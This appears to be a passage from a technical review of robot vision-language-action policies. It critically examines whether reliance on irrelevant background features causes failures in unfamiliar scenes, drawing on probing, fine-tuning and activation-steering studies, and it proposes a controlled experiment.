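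The researchers then compared each success rate with NMR@10, the share of the top tenth of pixels by ISS that lies in the nuisance region. Over the 205 combinations of task and seed, the correlation was *r* = −0.77, so policies tended to do worse on tasks where more of the influential pixels showed walls and clutter. A linear fit accounts for 59 per cent of the variance in success (*r*² = 0.59), but this does not show what share of the failures nuisance reliance causes.

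#### How much novelty can explain

Pooling seen and unseen tasks could create a correlation by itself. A new task might raise NMR because the images are unfamiliar, and lower success because the policy never learned the movement. The published success rates limit how much this can explain. Whether a task is seen or unseen accounts for only about 24 per cent of the variance in success across the 41 tasks. Even if novelty gets all the credit for that part, NMR must account for at least 35 of the remaining 76 percentage points. The correlation within the two groups, taken together, must therefore be at least

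√((0.59 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24)) ≈ 0.68

in size. Novelty in this simple sense can inflate the result but can't produce it. Individual tasks point the same way. π0.5 removed a USB stick from a computer in 98.4 per cent of trials, although the task belongs to the least familiar group, and it never managed to put a ring on a square peg, which it had trained on.

Other differences between tasks are harder to rule out. The three training tasks with no successes were the peg task, placing cups on a holder, and fitting shapes into a sorter, all of which demand precision. If the decisive objects in such tasks are small, their size could make the tasks difficult and, because the masks are coarse, also raise NMR even if the policy ignored the wall.

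#### Five seeds, 41 tasks

The 205 data points contain much less information than their number suggests. On 13 of the 18 seen tasks, the success rate was the same for all five seeds. On the task of putting money in a safe, it was 28 per cent, or 7 trials out of 25, every time. With independent trials, a rate of 28 per cent would normally vary by about 9 percentage points from one seed to the next, so the seeds must have repeated nearly the same trials.

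The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.71 to −0.82 if all 205 points are treated as independent. Counting only the 41 tasks is safer, and widens the interval to between −0.61 and −0.87. Zhang and colleagues chose *k* = 10 because it gave the strongest correlation of the five values they tried. This probably exaggerates the result only a little, since the correlation was negative at all five.

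#### Failure as a cause of high NMR

A more serious possibility is that failure raises NMR. The researchers call their method "strictly offline", which suggests they computed ISS from recorded demonstrations. But when they describe the correlation, they pair ISS with the 25 trials they scored for success. If the images came from those trials, a robot that missed its target would have contributed many frames of its arm wandering over an empty part of the table.

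If NMR is 0.15 while the arm approaches an object and 0.45 after it has missed, successful episodes average 0.15, and failed episodes that spend half their time in each phase average 0.30. A task with 80 per cent success then averages 0.18, and one with 20 per cent success averages 0.27. Across such tasks, NMR has a perfect negative correlation with success, even though the misses had nothing to do with the wall. Computing NMR only from frames before the first error, or from the same demonstrations for every policy, would remove this problem.

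The correlation also compares one model's results across different tasks, but a developer choosing between two policies needs to know whether the one with the lower NMR does better on the same tasks. The trials tested new tasks and new object positions but not changes to the wall, which is when ignoring the wall should help most.

### Warning signs before a failure

Another correlation involves the network's internal activations. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced success on five LIBERO-Long tasks from 57 to 17 per cent. They trained a linear probe on one layer's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure.

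Within failed episodes, the probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.972, so it nearly always ranked a step just before failure above an earlier one. A baseline that measured how much the action varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than chance. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

Elapsed time may explain much of the high score. When the detectors found no wrong object, drop or stall, the researchers set the moment of failure at the episode's time limit. In those episodes, the steps before failure are the last ones, so elapsed time alone would identify them perfectly. The training and test episodes also used the same tasks, starting states and random seed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this overlap and describe the result as retrospective.

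In one control condition, which changed the image's colours, OpenVLA succeeded in all 100 episodes, although it had failed in 43 of 100 with the original colours. An error in the set-up or the logging seems more likely than a colour change eliminating every failure. The probe is also impractical as an alarm at the threshold used, because it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode under normal conditions.

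Neither correlation shows how changing the representation would affect success. Experiments that train a policy in different ways come closer to showing this.

### Preserving what the vision-language model learned

Several groups suspect that training on robot data damages the general visual features that a policy inherits from pretraining. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) made three changes to protect these features. They gave the policy two vision encoders and froze one. They wrote actions as ordinary digits, such as "0.0312", so that the network could reuse what it had learned about numbers. They drew half of every training batch from image-and-text data.

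Researchers trained versions of OpenVLA and π0 on the same robot dataset and tested them on four simulated tasks in three settings. The first setting closely matched the training images, the second had the background removed, and the third varied the backgrounds, lighting, table textures, distractors and camera positions. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar images | No background | Varied images |
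|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0 | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| OpenVLA, digits and mixed data | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| OpenVLA, all three changes | 78.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| π0 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 53.2 |
| π0, all three changes | 69.2 | 61.2 | 59.9 |

With all three changes, success on the varied images rose by 24 points for OpenVLA and by nearly 7 for π0. However, π0 improved about as much on familiar images. Varying the images lowered success by 9.4 points for the original π0 and 9.3 for the modified version, so the modified policy was better at the tasks but about as sensitive to the change of scene. The original OpenVLA did worst on the familiar images, which is unexpected because it was trained on similar ones. The familiar backdrop may have interfered with its performance, or the settings may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

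The best evidence in the table comes from the two modified versions of OpenVLA. They did equally well on familiar images, but the one with the frozen encoder did 3.5 points better on varied images. The frozen encoder therefore probably helped specifically with the variation, though the effect is small. However, the two versions scored almost the same (76.2 and 76.4 per cent) on the no-background test, which comes closest to a causal measure of how much a policy relies on irrelevant features.

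The results for wording are clearer. The two versions of π0 picked up a can about equally often with the original instruction (84.3 and 83.4 per cent). With a paraphrase such as "grasp the can", the success rate fell to 42.2 per cent for the unmodified version and 55.4 per cent for the modified one. The modified version depended less on the instruction's exact wording, which is irrelevant to the task, even though only the unmodified version had trained on varied instructions.

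Grover and colleagues also show that their encoders' features separate the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, better than features from ordinary robot training. This supports the claim that the method preserves general visual knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the robot uses that knowledge to choose an action.

#### Aligning a policy with a frozen vision model

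Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, fine-tune OpenVLA with an additional loss that penalises the policy when the visual features in its middle layers drift from those of a frozen vision model. They report a relative gain of up to 10 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning in unfamiliar simulated conditions. A 10 per cent relative gain would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to 55 per cent.

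The argument that fine-tuning damages representations rests partly on attention maps and two-dimensional plots of activations. In OpenVLA, attention was more diffuse than in an ordinary vision-language model, and the activations for cups, bottles and knives overlapped more. Both findings are observational, so they don't establish whether these differences affect the robot's behavior.

VL-Think is a behavioural test in which a robot has to put a carrot on the board that shows a named colour, shape, traffic sign or other symbol. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so failures should come from choosing the wrong board. OpenVLA did much worse than the vision-language model it came from, which only had to say whether it saw the board and where. OpenVLA could still distinguish colours but did badly on arrows, traffic signs and weather symbols.

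Kachaev and colleagues interpret this as forgotten knowledge, but a grounding gap would produce the same result. Probing OpenVLA's activations for the boards' symbols would help separate the two explanations. If a probe could still identify the sign at the correct board, fine-tuning would not have erased the knowledge, and the policy would be failing to use it.

#### Counterfactual instructions

CAST adds counterfactual instruction labels to existing robot recordings instead of changing the loss. The example of two rooms suggests this remedy. A gain from this method would be easier to interpret than a gain from better visual features, because target replacement could measure the intended change directly. Researchers could instruct the policy to target each visible object, before and after the extra training, then test whether the policies that switched objects more reliably also did better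 on new tasks.

### Adding scene structure to a world-action model

*Phoenix* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to give a world-action model better features for objects and space. World-action models often use a video autoencoder, a network that compresses frames into codes from which it can rebuild them. These codes preserve appearance but do not necessarily make depth or object positions easy to use. Phoenix keeps the codes and adds features from an encoder that learned to reproduce the outputs of two other networks, one trained on three-dimensional geometry and one on video. A component called CS-VAE compresses these features over several frames. The paper uses the word "causally" to describe CS-VAE, but this means only that each code is computed without later frames.

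Phoenix succeeded in 94.8 per cent of 10,030 trials on LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs the LIBERO tasks in seven ways. The role of the features is clearer from a comparison of versions without robot pretraining. The table gives their percentage success rates for four of the disturbances and for all seven together. The first five versions use simple compression or no compression.

| Features added to the video codes | Background | Robot's start | Wording | Layout | All seven |
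|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 69.0 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.2 | 66.2 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| VGGT-Ω | 85.0 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 86.9 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 83.2 |
| Phoenix encoder | 86.4 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Phoenix encoder with CS-VAE | 87.7 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 88.2 |

The full design improved overall success by 11.3 points, and the researchers varied only the visual features and their compression. This is good evidence that the choice of representation affects success when conditions change. But adding DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, raised success with new backgrounds by 24 points and lowered overall success by 2.5 points, mainly because the policy coped worse with changed wording and camera angles. A policy can therefore become much less sensitive to the background without becoming more robust in general.

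#### Probes and predicted images

Zheng and colleagues also probed six encoders for depth, object identity and the effect of camera motion. Their Phoenix encoder had the best average rank, but encoders with good probe scores did not reliably produce good policies. DINOv2 did well on the depth and object probes, yet adding its successor, DINOv3, made the policy worse than adding no encoder. V-JEPA 2 did badly on the same probes, but its successor helped the policy more than any other existing encoder. The comparison is loose because the policies used later versions of DINO and V-JEPA than the probes did.

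The Phoenix paper interprets Phoenix's better predictions of future frames as a sign that the policy models how manipulation works. But without robot pretraining, Phoenix predicted LIBERO-Plus frames barely better than Fast-WAM did, with a signal-to-noise score of 20.96 decibels against 20.75. This version of Phoenix had a success rate of 88.2 per cent, while the paper's main comparison gives 51.5 per cent for Fast-WAM. Success rates can evidently differ widely even when the predicted frames are almost equal in quality.

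The predictions also can't be an effect model in the sense used here. In Phoenix, the positions that generate images can't attend to the actions, so the network forecasts what usually follows the current scene and would make the same forecast whichever action the robot was about to take. A better forecast may still help it choose an action, because the positions that generate actions can attend to the predicted images.

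### Altering a policy that has already been trained

A new training method changes many things at once, so researchers can better isolate a representation's contribution by starting from one trained policy and changing only part of it.

#### Removing distracting image tokens

DTP, a framework that Zhang and colleagues discuss, uses attention heatmaps to find image tokens that distract a policy and removes them. In principle this is close to the ideal experiment, because the action cannot depend on a token that has been removed. But attention is a poor guide to which tokens the action depends on, so DTP may remove useful tokens or keep harmful ones. Removing tokens also gives the network an input unlike any in its training. A convincing test would compare DTP with removing the same number of random background tokens, in scenes where the background has changed, and would measure how much the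 policy relies on irrelevant features as well as how often it succeeds.

#### Training only selected attention heads

*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a policy to a new task by changing only a small part of it. The method records each attention head's activations on 20 demonstrations. For every moment, it finds the moments in other demonstrations where the head's activations were most similar and averages the actions taken there. A head scores well if this average is close to the correct action. The method then fine-tunes the 20 highest-scoring heads and the feed-forward networks in the same layers.

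π0.5 was trained to put a marker in a mug, then tested on a real robot arm with 40 trials per condition. LoRA, the standard method in the table, trains small matrices added throughout the network. Figures are success rates in per cent.

| Condition | Standard fine-tuning | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained task, usual scene | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Objects of a different form | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Distractor objects | 30.0 | 40.0 |
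| Unseen task, picking up a mug | 42.5 | 65.0 |

The policy with the selected heads did better in new scenes, but it was already 10 points ahead in the usual scene. Distractors lowered both versions' scores by 32.5 points, and changing the objects' form lowered them by 40 and 35 points. As with π0 in Grover and colleagues' study, most of the advantage in the new scenes was already present in the usual one. The result on the unseen task is more impressive because the gap widened to 22.5 points.

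When Mitra and colleagues selected heads by a method they abbreviate as CMA, success on the marker task was 15 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for their own method. CMA presumably stands for causal mediation analysis, which ranks components by intervening on them. If so, the heads with the largest measured effects on the action were poor choices for fine-tuning. Mitra and colleagues' own method scores heads purely by correlation, and they did not measure whether the fine-tuned policy depended less on backgrounds or more on objects.

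#### Steering towards undisturbed activations

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) changed models' activations while the robot faced a disturbance. They tested three world-action models on LIBERO-Long tasks with a rotated camera, a different starting gripper position or noisy images. They ran each model on pairs of inputs that differed only in the disturbance, subtracted the disturbed activations from the normal ones, and averaged the differences to get a direction, *a*.

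The simplest method adds *a* to the activations with a fixed strength *γ*:

*x* ← *x* + *γa*

This can overshoot, because it adds the same amount even if the activations are already normal. The researchers' own method, WA-LQR, first measures how far the activations lie along the direction *v* of the difference. If *β*\* is the desired value, the remaining gap is

*α* = *β*\* − *v* · *z*

where *z* is a compressed version of the activations. The correction is proportional to *α*. If the target is 5 and the current value is 3, the controller corrects a gap of 2, and at a value of 5 it does nothing. It calculates the strength of the correction for each layer by weighing the remaining gap against the size of the change.

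The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper start | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper start | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
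| LingBot-VA, gripper start | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The improvements under noise for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT are far larger than the standard errors of about 4 or 5 points. Only the activations changed, while the weights, task and disturbed images stayed the same, so this is the strongest evidence so far that part of a model's internal response to a nuisance causes failures in a new scene. The effects for the camera and gripper are smaller, roughly two standard errors for Cosmos-Policy.

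The correct movement depends on the gripper's position but not on noise. Entirely normal activations would therefore give the policy the wrong position for its arm. Steering may have helped with unfamiliar starting positions because it removed the signs of an unfamiliar start but kept enough information about the actual position. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would also show how much the steering direction matters.

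Before steering, the researchers measured how well a flat boundary could separate normal from disturbed activations. Models and tasks with clearer separation benefited more from steering. LingBot-VA showed little separation and gained little from steering, which the researchers take to mean that it is hard to steer. But it succeeded in 59 per cent of noisy trials without steering, more than twice as often as Cosmos-Policy, so its activations may simply react less to noise and leave less to correct.

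The method requires examples of the disturbance in advance, so it helps in new scenes where the kind of disturbance is already known. Directions from one task also work only on tasks with similar activations. COAST steers VLA policies with conceptors, matrices that strengthen or weaken many directions in activation space at once. Using more directions can capture a more complex pattern, but it makes it harder to tell which encoded feature caused an improvement.

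### Correct intentions and failed movements

Better representations can't help much if the policy already chooses the right object and then fails to pick it up. The paper on INT-ACT, a suite of 50 tasks, reports that policies often showed sound intentions in unfamiliar conditions but failed to carry them out.

Other results are consistent with this. After Fang and colleagues removed the usual target from the scene, π0.5 still failed in about a fifth of the attempts in which it touched the requested object, if we treat that contact as a rough sign of correct intention. Zhang and colleagues' π0.5 never succeeded on some tasks despite training, and these may be further examples.

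If a robot can succeed only when its intention is right, its success rate is

P(success) = P(right intention) × P(execution | right intention)

If the intention factor is 0.9 and the execution factor is 0.4, the robot succeeds in 36 per cent of trials. Perfect intentions would raise this only to 40 per cent, while improving execution to 0.8 would double it to 72 per cent. An experimenter who improved the encoding of objects in such a policy would see little effect on success and might wrongly conclude that the encoding doesn't matter.

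However, a policy can fail in execution because of a poor representation. It might identify the right mug but encode the handle's position to within only three centimetres. Observers would credit it with the right intention, but it would still fail to fetch the mug. INT-ACT's finding therefore suggests that recognising the right object is not enough, but it leaves open whether more precise spatial representations would improve execution.

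In the target replacement tests, π0.5 failed in the opposite way, because it usually went to the wrong object and often handled it competently. Which failure is more common probably depends on the test. A scene with several familiar objects and a changed instruction tests whether the policy chooses the right object, while an unfamiliar object or camera angle makes the movement harder.

### Broader training data

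Black and colleagues' tests of π0.5 in unfamiliar homes show that broader training can improve generalisation. But those tests and Physical Intelligence's claims for π0.7 concern only success, so they don't establish whether that success depends causally on the policies' internal representations.

Tests of π0 and π0.5 after fine-tuning on LIBERO suggest that the improvement is uneven. The table shows success rates, in per cent, that Zheng and colleagues compiled for two benchmarks. LIBERO-Pro moves objects to other valid positions or changes the task's objects and goals.

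| Benchmark and change | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, camera | 13.8 | 75.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus, robot's start | 6.0 | 79.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus, background | 81.4 | 95.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus, layout | 68.9 | 87.0 |
| LIBERO-Pro, object position | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| LIBERO-Pro, task | 0.0 | 0.8 |

π0.5 had broader training than π0, and it was far more robust to new camera angles and starting positions. But it almost never completed a changed task. The two models also differ in design, so the data alone may not explain the gains. The gap between 87.0 per cent for new layouts and 20.8 per cent for new positions shows how much the result depends on the particular test, even when both involve rearranged objects.

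The newer model, π0.5, did worse than π0 on at least one measure of causal dependence. In Fang and colleagues' CF-Spatial scenes, it touched the requested object only a little more than half as often. This is one measure on one suite, and fine-tuning on LIBERO may have undone benefits of the original training. Still, this is a clear case of a model generalising better to many visual changes without using the instruction better.

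Swann and colleagues found a larger share of general features after training on DROID, which suggests that varied data affect representations. They did not show that those features caused better performance in new scenes.

Data can also have a large effect when the visual codes stay fixed. In Zheng and colleagues' main comparison on RoboTwin 2.0, Fast-WAM was trained in tidy scenes and had a success rate of 1.9 per cent in randomised ones. After pretraining on their full robot collection, it reached 47.7 per cent with the same kind of video codes. Phoenix reached 72.4 per cent with the same pretraining data. Increasing the data from a quarter of the collection to all of it raised Phoenix's success by 27.0 points and Fast-WAM's by 11.4. A better representation seems to make additional data more useful, so the two explanations can both be true. The networks trained on more data may also have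 learned better internal representations, but nobody compared their causal dependence before and after.

### The missing experiment

The studies above either measure reliance on irrelevant features without changing it, or change a policy in several ways and measure success. The missing experiment would reduce reliance on the nuisance region without changing anything else about the policy, then measure success in new scenes.

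Xing and colleagues' test with two bags and two cameras comes closest to showing such a link. Adding recordings of a third object reduced π0's use of the shortcut and raised its success with swapped cameras. But the researchers measured shortcut use and success in the same trials, and the two aren't independent, because a robot that takes the shortcut goes to the wrong bag and fails. The extra recordings may also have improved π0 in other ways.

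A simulator would allow a cleaner version. An experimenter could start with one policy and continue its training in two ways. For the first version, the experimenter would replace the wall and clutter in each training image and penalise the policy when its action changed:

loss = imitation error + *c* × ‖action(original image) − action(changed background)‖²

The second version would get the same images and amount of training, with *c* set to zero. Both would see the new backgrounds, so the comparison would separate the effect of the penalty from that of more varied data. Training several versions with different values of *c* would show whether success rises steadily as reliance falls.

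The experimenter would then have to confirm that the penalty had only its intended effect. Swapping in backgrounds that neither version had seen should change the first version's action less. Both versions should respond equally when a cup moves by a known distance, switch objects equally often when the instruction changes, and succeed equally often in familiar scenes. Without these checks, the experimenter might miss that the policy ignores the wall only because it ignores most of the image. The experimenter should use the same recorded frames for every measurement of reliance in both versions, so that differences in failure can't affect the results.

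Researchers would need to test success separately with new backgrounds, moved objects and new tasks. If nuisance reliance causes failures, the first version should succeed more often with new backgrounds and about as often when only the cup moves. If it did better in all three tests, the penalty would probably have improved something besides background reliance. If its nuisance reliance fell but its success with new backgrounds did not rise, NMR would be measuring something that rarely determines whether the robot succeeds.

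The test would need enough trials to detect a modest effect. With success rates near 50 per cent and 1,000 episodes per version, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gain of 5 points would be detectable. The test would also need several independent training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance.

A quicker experiment could change the camera image instead of the policy's weights. In a scene with a new background and moved objects, the simulator can restore the familiar background while keeping the new object positions, the shadows on the table and the view of the arm. If success returns to its normal level, the background caused the failures. If the robot still fails with a moved cup in front of the familiar background, the cause lies in how it represents or responds to the cup.
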